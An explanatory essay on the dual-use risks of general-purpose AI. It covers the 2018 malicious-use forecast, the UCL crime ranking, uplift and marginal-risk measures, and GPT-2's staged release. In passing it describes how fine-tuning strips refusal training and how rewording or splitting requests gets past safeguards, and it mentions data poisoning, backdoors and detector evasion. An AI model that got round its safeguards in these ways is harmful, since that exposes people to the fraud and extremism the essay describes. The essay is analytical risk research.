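# Dual-use risks of general-purpose AI: early warnings, foundation models and observed misuse

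## What is dual use, and how can a warning about it be tested?

A technology or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs, and the industrial chemistry that gave farmers cheap fertiliser also contributed to the chemical weapons of the First World War. From about 2016, researchers warned that artificial intelligence was also dual-use, because people could turn AI built for good ends against other people, their computers and their societies. Most of those warnings assumed that each AI system would do one task, such as recognising faces or steering a drone.

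Developers then moved to foundation models, which they train on very broad data and anyone can adapt to many tasks the model was not built for. Most of what people now call general-purpose AI is a foundation model or a product built on one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates dual use with two ordinary abilities. Systems that write working code also help people write malware, and systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to harm others, which excludes accidents and malfunctions.

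### Three senses of the term

The narrowest sense of "dual use" is the one used in export control, the rules on what a company may ship abroad. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, whose analysts coined it in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Under BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, a section of the US Export Administration Regulations, a dual-use item has both civil applications and applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's definition, in EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, covers any item, including software and technology, with both civil and military uses. In practice, American officials work from the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories,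 including nuclear goods, lasers and sensors, and propulsion systems, according to the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items*.

Biologists worry more about knowledge than about goods, and their term is "dual use research of concern". Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, take the term's standard definition from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. It covers research that could reasonably produce results that threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security, or that someone could directly misuse to cause harm. The disputes over such research were about whether the knowledge was worth the danger, and did not involve anyone planning a weapon. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus and, late in the revision of their paper, added a statement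 that the work would help protect public health. Some years later others altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air among mammals, and gave the same justification. Critics doubted it, a moratorium followed, and a freeze on US federal funding lasted until 2017.

In its broadest sense, dual use covers any technology that people could use for good or bad purposes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis object that this includes nearly everything. A kitchen knife is a household necessity and also the weapon in at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest also requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. That seems reasonable, though with AI, large-scale harm can come from many small harms, such as a million fraudulent emails. Although it includes so much, the broad sense suits AI best, because much of the harm people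 fear from AI, such as fraud, involves neither soldiers nor pathogens.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a forecast by 26 researchers, uses "dual use" in nearly the broadest sense. It describes AI as "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is". Some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not, so automating intelligence will automate some of both. The paper's examples are software that examines programs for security flaws, which both attackers and defenders can use, and delivery drones, which need not differ much from drones that carry explosives.

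If the remark is right, it is a problem for rules based on lists. A list entry describes an item by its properties, such as a laser's power. This works when those properties stay the same after the sale and indicate fairly well what the item is for. A general-purpose model meets neither condition, since its new owner can retrain it and the same model can draft a sales letter or a fraudulent one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which helped establish the term "foundation model", similarly argues that the effects of such a model are harder to forecast than those of a system with a well-specified purpose, because it is an intermediate product that others adapt.

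The comparison with human intelligence has limits, though, because nobody can copy a skilled human thousands of times. Brundage and colleagues themselves stressed how cheaply AI systems scale and how fast they spread. Generality also doesn't rule out every list of dangerous systems, and lawmakers have since tried to define dangerous models by their size or abilities.

### How people build, adapt and obtain a model

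How developers make and release a model affects who can misuse it and who would notice. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between units. In pretraining, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the data, but they do not add abilities one by one. The model gains a broad range of abilities from broad data, some of them unexpected.

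Redirecting a finished model, by prompting or fine-tuning, is far cheaper than training one. Prompting means giving the model an instruction in ordinary language, which leaves its weights unchanged and requires no technical training. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset, which changes the weights. Developers use it to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone else with access to the weights can use it to undo those refusals. Fine-tuning can take very little data. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with a stronger model.

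Developers release models in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can then monitor requests, filter them, and ban accounts. These measures and refusal training are the model's safeguards, but users can sometimes still get harmful output by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download, run and modify. Researchers and smaller companies gain a lot from this. But the developer cannot recall the model, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody sees what users do with it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the misuse risk from an open-weight model with dangerous capabilities as persistent and irreversible. It also notes that open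 models trail the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

The warning "AI will help criminals" is hard to test because it doesn't specify which AI or what it would help with. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) first specify a system X and a malicious use Y. They then separate three levels of evidence: whether X can do Y at all (plausibility), how well it does Y (performance), and whether people actually use X for Y (observed use).

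Phishing is a good worked example. A phishing message tricks its target into giving up information or money by looking trustworthy. Spear phishing uses details about the individual target, and the sender often poses as a friend or colleague. It works better but takes skilled labour, since someone has to research each victim. Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would do much of this work and let attackers send personalised messages in bulk.

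The usual way to test plausibility is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Here they would try to get a model to write a convincing personalised message, and a single success would be enough to show that the misuse is plausible. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 study by Hazell that tested language models on phishing emails. Such tests are quick, and developers can run them before releasing a model, when it has not yet harmed anyone.

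Negative test results are hard to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or the testers may have prompted it badly. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. In one of their examples, researchers improved a model's performance by putting "Take a deep breath" in front of the task. They therefore favour a safety margin, which would count a near miss as plausible if later fine-tuning might close the gap. The choice of testers also matters, since employees who believe their company wants to ship a product may play down what they find.

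A positive result is also limited, because a model that can write one good phishing email may still be useless to a criminal. Performance tests try to measure how useful it would be. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are cheap and repeatable, but the answers often leak into the training data, and the questions don't closely resemble real fraud. Experiments are more realistic. In a field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 US state legislators, whose offices answered the AI-written ones only a few percent less often. For phishing, Goldstein and Sastry suggest using the fake phishing emails that companies already send to train their staff. Researchers could randomly assign AI-written and human-written versions and count the clicks. They would also want to know the cost of each message, because a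 model that only matched a human fraudster could still change the business if its messages cost almost nothing to produce.

Even a well-run trial of this kind would leave some questions unanswered. Office workers in a training exercise may not behave like pensioners at home. Researchers may test a model with its safeguards on, while criminals use a copy without them. No ethics board would approve the most informative experiment, which would be to give the tool to a criminal gang and observe how they use it.

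Observing actual use removes the need to guess what attackers would do, and those guesses can be badly wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recount that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Investigators therefore try to establish exactly how a technology was used, by whom and how often, drawing on company monitoring, journalism, open-source investigation and incident databases.

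For phishing, a provider might notice one account producing hundreds of fake bank notices, or a reporter might find fraudsters trading advice about models on a forum. The emails victims receive are less useful as evidence, since an email does not normally show which model wrote it, if any did. The provider's logs can be ambiguous too, because a reminder about an unpaid invoice could be legitimate or fraudulent depending on who sent it to whom. Goldstein and Sastry describe the same difficulty with influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shift public opinion or behaviour.

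The levels need not come in order, and a surprising real-world case often leads testers back to laboratory tests. The framework's inventors acknowledge two limits. First, it can only be used to test for misuse that somebody has thought of. Second, it deals mainly with people who use AI and much less with agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools and little human direction. The second limit matters more now than it did in 2024.

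### Uplift and marginal risk

Performance needs a comparison, and two terms supply it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) expresses it as a ratio:

U = (performance of the human with AI) / (performance of the human alone)

A value of 1 means that the AI made no difference. Suppose a novice fraudster gets 2 clicks per hundred emails alone and 10 with a model, so that U is 5. The ratio would also be 5 if the figures were 0.02 and 0.1, though hardly anyone would worry about so few clicks, and it is undefined if the novice gets no clicks alone. The ratio also depends on which outcome is measured. An expert might get 10 clicks per hundred emails either way, for a U of 1, but write twenty emails an hour with the model and one without it. In clicks per hour, the expert's U is 20. For cases where the AI might do better without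 the human, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* offers a second ratio, which divides by the higher of the human's performance alone and the AI's alone.

Organisations define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK institute uses it only for help that bad actors might get with real-world harmful tasks. Anthropic has used it without a methodological definition, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says uplift is not well defined and is therefore hard to measure. It recommends recording success at many points along a task instead of testing for uplift as a single yes or no.

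Randomised trials, which decide by chance which participants get access to AI, are the best way to show that AI caused a difference. But they can also go wrong, for example if participants in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot or the developer updates the model partway through. The trial guidelines advise treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and model, not about AI in general.

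Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Uplift describes a person's abilities, whereas marginal risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and what obstacles they face. For example, a model could give novices a great deal of uplift in writing malicious emails but add little risk if mail filters caught them all. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing marginal risk and concluded that research at the time was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added to existing technology.

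In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which alarmed policymakers. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the study never checked whether a search engine would have served the students as well, and follow-up work that did measure uplift produced less clear results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of attacks such as phishing when attackers make no significant use of AI, then recalculates it with AI in full use.

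The main weakness of a marginal-risk test is the choice of baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of weapons and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet search. A developer could instead compare it with rival models, which the paper warns could let total risk grow exponentially. If each of five successive releases adds 10 percent to the risk left by the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk even though total risk has risen by 61 percent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this effect to a frog in slowly heating water. A marginal-risk figure is close to meaningless without a stated baseline, and a fixed baseline from before general-purpose AI is probably the safest choice for judging an old warning.

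### Where the evidence runs out

People who misuse AI mostly try to hide it. Goldstein and Sastry expect many cases to go undetected, and these may differ from the known ones. If skilled fraudsters are caught less often than careless ones, the known cases could make misuse look more amateurish than it is. Gathering more cases of the same kind would not correct this bias and might reinforce it. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting gap in evidence on AI-assisted scams, blackmail and intimate imagery made without consent. Researchers have documented many instances, but systematic data on how common or severe they are remain limited.

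Much of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they detected and stopped on their own services. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but poor evidence of how often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tried to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, found that companies that invest more in detection report more violations, and that the criteria may shift over time. A rising count may therefore reflect more misuse or just better detection. Companies also cannot monitor the open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

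Incident databases have similar faults. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes reports. It records a malware campaign once, however many victims there were, and contains few examples of safeguards that worked, because organisations seldom report them.

That last gap makes it hard to judge a warning that people heeded. Brundage and colleagues forecast the attacks they expected if defenders did not build adequate defences. If such an attack never came, the forecast may have been wrong, or defenders may have acted on the warning. Any failed prediction could be excused this way, but the excuse can be checked. Researchers can test a model with its safeguards removed, and investigators can look for the attack where those defences are missing, such as in open-weight models or countries with weak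 mail filtering. If the attack is rare there too, and the unprotected model performs poorly, the warning was probably wrong, at least for the models of that time.

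## What did the early warnings predict?

The fullest early warning was a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The workshop, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Researchers had already written much about bias and accidents in AI, and a few had analysed particular misuses, such as an enemy taking over autonomous weapons, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no study of malicious use as a whole.

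Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They concentrated on machine learning, in which a system improves at a task through experience. They defined malicious use as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, which includes attacks on other people's AI systems as well as attacks that use AI. The five-year limit, which ended in early 2023, applied only to the technology, and they did not claim that every attack they described would happen by then.

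### From the properties of AI to kinds of attack

Brundage and colleagues start from properties that many AI systems share besides being dual-use. They call a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies would let it do the task many more times. Face recognition is both, because one trained system can watch many camera feeds for much less than human analysts would cost. AI can also outperform the best humans, as it already did at chess and Go. It lets people act anonymously and at a psychological distance, so an assassin who sends an autonomous weapon need not be present or look at the victim. New AI algorithms spread quickly, since researchers often reproduced them within days or weeks.

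Finally, AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker can add misleading examples to the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning. An attacker can also create adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the system misreads them, such as a picture of a stop sign with a few altered pixels.

The authors predicted from these properties that three things would change if defenders failed to prepare. One was that familiar attacks would become more common because they would become cheaper. Suppose the skilled labour to research and deceive one victim costs 50 dollars, and one attempt in ten works. Each success then costs 500 dollars on average, so only victims with more than that to lose are worth targeting. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to one dollar, anyone with more than 10 dollars to lose is worth targeting. Cheaper attacks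 also attract criminals who could not afford them before and let existing criminals attack more often.

Brundage and colleagues added that anonymity and distance might make people more willing to attack, but they gave weaker evidence for this. They noted that even military drone operators, who still have to observe their targets and fire, often develop post-traumatic stress, and inferred that removing this experience could have a large effect on an attacker's psychology. The example shows that killing from a distance is traumatic, but not that attackers who suffered less would attack more.

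The authors also expected attacks that people could not carry out unaided. Most people cannot convincingly imitate another person's voice, but speech software was getting better at it. AI could steer every drone in a large swarm, which no team of humans could do. It could also let malware make its own decisions inside a computer with no outside connection, where it cannot receive instructions. The spread of AI would also create new things to attack. If one server controlled many robots, a successful attack on the server could make them all fail at once.

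The remaining predicted change was in the typical attack, which would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit the weaknesses of AI. Attackers usually have to choose between many crude attacks, such as mass phishing, and fewer tailored ones, such as spear phishing. Automation would ease this trade-off. The same reasoning applies to violence. In one imagined attack, drones use face recognition to kill chosen members of a crowd, in place of a less discriminating weapon.

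This is a good argument that attacks will get cheaper, but it is less clear whether victims will end up worse off, because the same properties help defenders. Brundage and colleagues give the example of spam filters, which work better when one company filters mail for a huge number of users and learns from all of it. They left open the long-run balance between attack and defence, but they thought it would be much harder to protect people from manipulation than to protect computers from hacking. They also expected attackers to have the advantage in the physical world for some time, because drones are cheap and widely sold while defences against them are expensive.

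### The nineteen scenarios

The report illustrates the argument with 19 scenarios in three domains. Each row of this table restates one scenario as a prediction and gives an observation that would confirm it.

| Domain | Prediction | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Software collects a victim's online details and writes personalised bait in the style of a real contact | Fraudsters using AI to research victims and write to them in bulk |
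| Digital | AI speeds up the discovery of security flaws and the writing of code to exploit them | An attack through a flaw that AI found |
| Digital | AI selects targets, evades detection and adapts during a break-in | A break-in in which AI did much of the work |
| Digital | Bots that behave like human visitors overwhelm an online service | An outage that investigators trace to such bots |
| Digital | Criminals automate chores such as payments and conversations with ransomware victims | A gang using a chatbot to deal with its victims |
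| Digital | Machine learning ranks possible victims by wealth and willingness to pay | A gang choosing victims from such a ranking |
| Digital | Attackers poison training data to damage consumer AI models or hide backdoors in them | A poisoned model in a real product |
| Digital | Outsiders reconstruct a private model by sending it many queries | A working copy of a commercial model obtained this way |
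| Physical | Terrorists turn commercial drones or driverless vehicles into weapons | An attack with a commercial autonomous system |
| Physical | AI gives unskilled people abilities such as long-range shooting | An untrained attacker using a self-aiming weapon |
| Physical | One person or a small group attacks with many autonomous machines | A large attack by very few people |
| Physical | Robots cooperate in swarms to watch large areas or attack quickly | An attack by drones that coordinate with one another |
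| Physical | Autonomous weapons act long after launch and far from the attacker | An attack by a machine that had no link to its operator |
| Political | States automate the analysis of images and sound to suppress dissent | Police action against critics based on such analysis |
| Political | Realistic fake videos show leaders making inflammatory remarks | A fake of this kind that people take for real |
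| Political | Personalised disinformation targets voters in swing districts | A campaign using AI to tailor false messages to individuals |
| Political | AI analyses social networks to find influential people to bribe or deceive | An influence operation selecting its targets this way |
| Political | Bots flood information channels with false or distracting material | A flood that makes real information hard to find |
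| Political | Platforms' ranking algorithms steer users towards or away from content to manipulate them | Evidence that somebody set or exploited a ranking for this purpose |

The 19 scenarios overlap, so they are not independent predictions. One person attacking with a swarm of drones would confirm at least two of them. Some are also harder to check than others, because a fake video of a president soon becomes public but a gang may never reveal that it ranked its victims by wealth.

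Short stories accompany some of the scenarios. In one, large companies and governments use neural networks to find flaws in their own software. A year or two later, criminal gangs adopt the same methods to build ransomware and extort 300 euros each from tens of millions of people. In another, a cleaning robot follows a ministry's own robots of the same make into the building, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The police trace it to a shop where the buyer paid in cash, and the investigation ends there.

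When the report came out, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack, though they noted that investigators might not be able to distinguish AI from human labour or simple automation. The known cases were experiments by security researchers. At ZeroFox, for instance, researchers had built a system that wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests and got a high rate of clicks on its links. This is evidence that such attacks were plausible and some evidence of their performance, but not evidence of observed use. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62 percent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues also expected such attacks soon, if they had not already happened.

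### What the report left out

Some of the gaps were deliberate. Brundage and colleagues excluded accidents, which they left to AI safety researchers, and indirect threats to security, such as mass unemployment. They also excluded dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as companies cutting corners on safety to beat a rival. They still called these threats real and urgent.

Brundage and colleagues gave no such explanation for leaving out biological and chemical weapons. None of the 19 scenarios involves AI helping someone make a pathogen or a poison. The text mentions these fields elsewhere, mainly as models for governing AI. It discusses the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists promoted a moratorium on certain genetic experiments, and the monitoring of chemical plants under weapons agreements. It also notes in passing that an attack on a facility holding weapons of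 mass destruction would be among the least likely harms, because the owners can afford good defences. The workshop's participants cannot all have been unfamiliar with the subject, since one came from the Organization for Global Biorisk Reduction. A likelier reason for the gap is that machine learning at the time recognised images and played games, and few people would have thought of asking it for laboratory advice.

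The report's scenarios also leave out sexual imagery, although the report mentions a real case. In late 2017, while it was still being written, people began using face-swapping software to make pornographic videos, and these "deepfakes" appeared in large numbers on Reddit. The report discusses them in one paragraph, as an early sign that people might stop trusting video and as an example of how platforms can slow the spread of a technique by banning it. It does not discuss the harm to the people whose faces appeared in the videos.

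The report's most revealing oversight was probably the harm these videos could do to the people shown in them. Someone concerned mainly with deception could regard the videos as fairly harmless because they were labelled as fictitious, but a person who finds her face in one might well disagree. The report defined malicious use broadly enough to include attacks on individuals, but its political scenarios were about leaders, voters and dissidents.

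### Other warnings of the period

Some earlier work on deliberate harm concerned a different kind of machine. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified the ways an AI system could become dangerous. He thought the film plot in which robots become self-aware and rebel was probably the least likely. As *The AI risk repository* (2024) explains, his scheme sorts cases by whether the system became dangerous before or after deployment, and by why. The cause can be someone's intention, a mistake, the environment or the system itself, which gives eight pathways. Using a language model to write fake news for political gain would count as intentional danger after deployment.

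In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) considered AI built to be malevolent. They observed that computer security researchers publish attacks as well as defences, whereas AI safety researchers had written hundreds of papers on building a safe machine and, to their knowledge, none on how someone might build a malevolent one. Their worst case was human extinction, a far more severe harm than phishing emails. Yampolskiy was also among the 2018 report's 26 authors.

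Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in 2017, drew lessons for AI from the history of other dual-use technologies. Brundage and colleagues describe it as covering similar topics to their own report, with more attention to American national security.

The most systematic attempt to decide which threats mattered most came from University College London. In 2020 Caldwell and colleagues published *AI-enabled future crime*, the results of a two-day workshop held in February 2019. The 31 delegates were 14 academics, seven people from companies and ten from the police, defence and other public bodies. They looked up to 15 years ahead, three times as far as Brundage and colleagues.

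Working in small groups, the delegates placed each crime on a grid whose columns held one, two, three, four, three, two and one squares. This forced them to put most crimes in the middle and only a few at the extremes. They did so separately for the harm to victims or society (h), the criminal's profit (p), how achievable the crime was (a) and how difficult it would be to defeat (d). Profit could mean money or any other criminal aim, including terror. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' results and put the four dimensions on a common scale. They then calculated overall concern as:

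concern = min(a + d, h + p)

The first sum roughly represents the chance of success, and the second the damage. The score is the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high. An easy but nearly harmless crime with an a + d of 2.5 and an h + p of −1 would score −1.

| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation; driverless vehicles as weapons; tailored phishing; disrupting AI-controlled systems; large-scale blackmail; AI-written fake news |
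| Medium | Criminal use of military robots; selling bogus AI products; data poisoning; cyberattacks that learn; autonomous attack drones; shutting people out of online services; tricking face recognition; manipulating financial markets |
| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms; burglar robots; evading AI detection; fake reviews; AI-assisted stalking; forging art or music |

The paper's abstract gives 18 categories, but its text describes the 20 in the table, as does *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), a news report on the study. Impersonation ranked highest overall and scored high on all four dimensions. The delegates imagined criminals posing as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents, or faking a video of a public figure behaving badly. None of the paper's examples under impersonation is sexual.

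Stalking ranked low because the delegates rated its harm as low. They accepted that it does terrible damage to its victims, but each case concerns one person and they saw no meaningful way to do it at scale. Yet if thousands of stalkers each used AI against one person, there would be thousands of victims. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that the delegates worried most about threats that scale, and that news about election interference and disinformation probably influenced the rankings.

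Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol's *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, published the same year, was a joint report by a security company, the United Nations crime research institute and the European Union's police agency. It separates "uses", in which criminals employ AI, from "abuses", in which they attack or trick someone else's AI. It also separates present threats, which needed documented cases or research, from future ones, for which no evidence yet existed. Digital Watch's *New report underlines malicious uses of artificial intelligence* lists ways AI could help criminals, including supporting ransomware attacks, fooling voice and image recognition, and helping malware search through documents. The joint report also includes a case study on deepfakes.

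Almost three years after the 2018 report, the evidence on malware had changed little. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol describe the use of AI to improve malware as "still in its infancy" and the attacks as mostly theoretical. For example, IBM researchers built DeepLocker to demonstrate malware that uses a neural network to hide its target's identity from analysts. The three organizations nevertheless call such techniques proof that criminals were already taking steps to use AI more widely. That does not follow, because the demonstrations were built by researchers, not criminals.

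### Scenarios without probabilities

The risk from an attack depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and a list of plausible attacks gives neither. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) notes that Yampolskiy's taxonomy covers pathways to danger regardless of their likelihood or severity. The same is true of the 19 scenarios.

Brundage and colleagues said that their scenarios were not definitive forecasts. Some might prove technically impossible within five years, and others might be possible but never happen. They also expected attackers to invent unforeseen uses. These caveats are honest, but they make the scenarios difficult to refute. Fake videos of politicians could be counted as a correct prediction if they appeared, while exploding cleaning robots could be treated as only an illustration if they did not.

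Other parts of the report make stronger claims. It predicted that malicious use of AI would grow along with ordinary use, just as criminals and terrorists had taken up electricity and computers. It also predicted that attacks would become harder to trace, and that developers and regulators would increasingly limit access to powerful systems. These predictions could turn out to be wrong, even though none of them is quantified.

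In 2018 there were no documented AI-based cyberattacks to count, so any probability would have been a guess, and the authors disagreed with one another about a good deal. Their main aim was to get defenders to prepare, and a plausible attack with serious consequences can justify some preparation even if nobody knows how likely it is. But a government with a limited budget also has to decide whether to address phishing or drone swarms first, and an unranked list is little help with that.

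The London workshop ranked the crimes only relative to one another. The delegates had to spread them across the grid, so some crime would have come top even if all of them had been very unlikely. Caldwell and colleagues also admit that they were unsure how to weight the four dimensions, and that the "profit" from a terrorist attack is not really comparable with the profit from embezzlement. So it seems fairest to judge these early lists mainly by which of the later harms they included and which they missed.

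### A separate tool for each crime

Most of these warnings were based on the assumption that a criminal would need a different AI system for each kind of crime. Caldwell and colleagues wrote that most AI work solves specific, well-defined tasks, and that a single system able to handle many kinds of task remained "a distant prospect". The demonstrations that Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol describe fit this assumption, because each tool could do only one of the jobs shown. One predicted which companies would fall for email fraud, another disguised malicious phone apps, and another probed web databases for weaknesses.

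Brundage and colleagues mostly reasoned in the same way. They advised predicting what AI would soon be able to do one task at a time, by asking, for example, whether a perfect simulation of the task existed or whether there was plenty of data on humans doing it well. They also noted that AI systems needed far more data and computing than people did to learn most tasks. On this view, each new crime would require someone with the skill and data to build a tool for it, unless a suitable one was already available. Brundage and colleagues expected many such tools to be available because researchers shared so much of their code.

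In their conclusion, they wrote that highly capable systems might eventually, in the longer term, need so little expertise to use that anyone could give them new and dangerous goals. They called this property "just add your own goals". It comes close to describing a general-purpose model, but none of the 19 scenarios depends on it. Yampolskiy's work also allowed for very general machines, but the danger he had in mind was a machine that had itself become malevolent, rather than an obedient one used by a fraudster.

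While the London workshop was in session, newspapers reported on a new AI text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release. The generator was an early sign of what was coming. In the published results, Caldwell and colleagues cite the story under only one crime, AI-written fake news, as a sign of how achievable that crime had become.

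## How did the warnings fare with the first large language models?

OpenAI, an American AI company, announced the text generator GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model, a system that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and gave it 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given an opening sentence or two, it could continue for a page in the same style. It could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some extent, although OpenAI had not trained it for those tasks. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

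In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI imagined four malicious uses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. These were close to several of the 2018 scenarios, and Miles Brundage, that forecast's first author, now worked at OpenAI. The company withheld the full model, its dataset and its training code, and published a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment, was not sure the decision was right, and knew that other researchers could build the same model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

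### Nine months of tests

In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each. It also partnered with four research institutions to study the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners found.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
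|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not in the survey |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. OpenAI had each version write 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* report about a seized North Korean ship. A program removed stray material such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and converted the total to a 1-to-10 scale, so 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of almost 3 out of 4.

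The average scores of GPT-2's two largest versions did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and OpenAI gave the small gain as a reason for releasing the full model. This argument concerns marginal risk, because anyone could already download the version with 774 million parameters. But averages matter less to a propagandist who can generate twenty stories and use the best one. Nineteen readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest. OpenAI reported that in an earlier test, which used samples selected by a person, 72 percent of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles.

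Some readers of the unselected stories noticed contradictions, and one complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected that the stories were fake news, but none suspected that a machine had written them.

Another partner, the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. Each resulting model reproduced the vocabulary and arguments of its sources, with occasional lapses, as when the white supremacist model produced a few lines attacking Christianity. CTEC had shown that this misuse was plausible, but had not yet tested whether readers would mistake the text for real extremist writing or be persuaded by it.

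OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's output with about 95 percent accuracy, in a test where half the samples were machine-written. On a real platform, the share would probably be far smaller. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of both machine and human posts. It would catch 950 machine-written posts but also flag 49,950 human ones, so only about 2 percent of the flagged posts would be machine-written. OpenAI thought a working detector would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Even at 99.9 percent, half the flagged posts in this example would be human-written.

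Fine-tuning a model made its text harder to detect. CTEC found that GROVER, a detector from outside OpenAI, missed most of the text from the models CTEC had fine-tuned to produce extremist writing. But GROVER almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flags on one network of accounts would be good reason for suspicion. OpenAI concluded that platforms should combine detectors with human judgment and with information about the accounts, such as how many share an internet address.

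By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but press coverage had prompted much of this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. Later they saw some interest in using the model for spam and phishing, but found no code for doing so. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. The monitoring was therefore very weak evidence about these groups, though fair evidence about amateurs.

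### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many AI researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The Next Web, a technology news site, recounts that the company briefed selected journalists before the announcement, while Matt Gardner, a critic of the release, knew of no researcher who had seen the large model. Headlines then called the AI too dangerous to release, although OpenAI had said only that it was unsure. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. He had a point about marginal risk, but OpenAI worried that machines would make fake news cheaper to produce.

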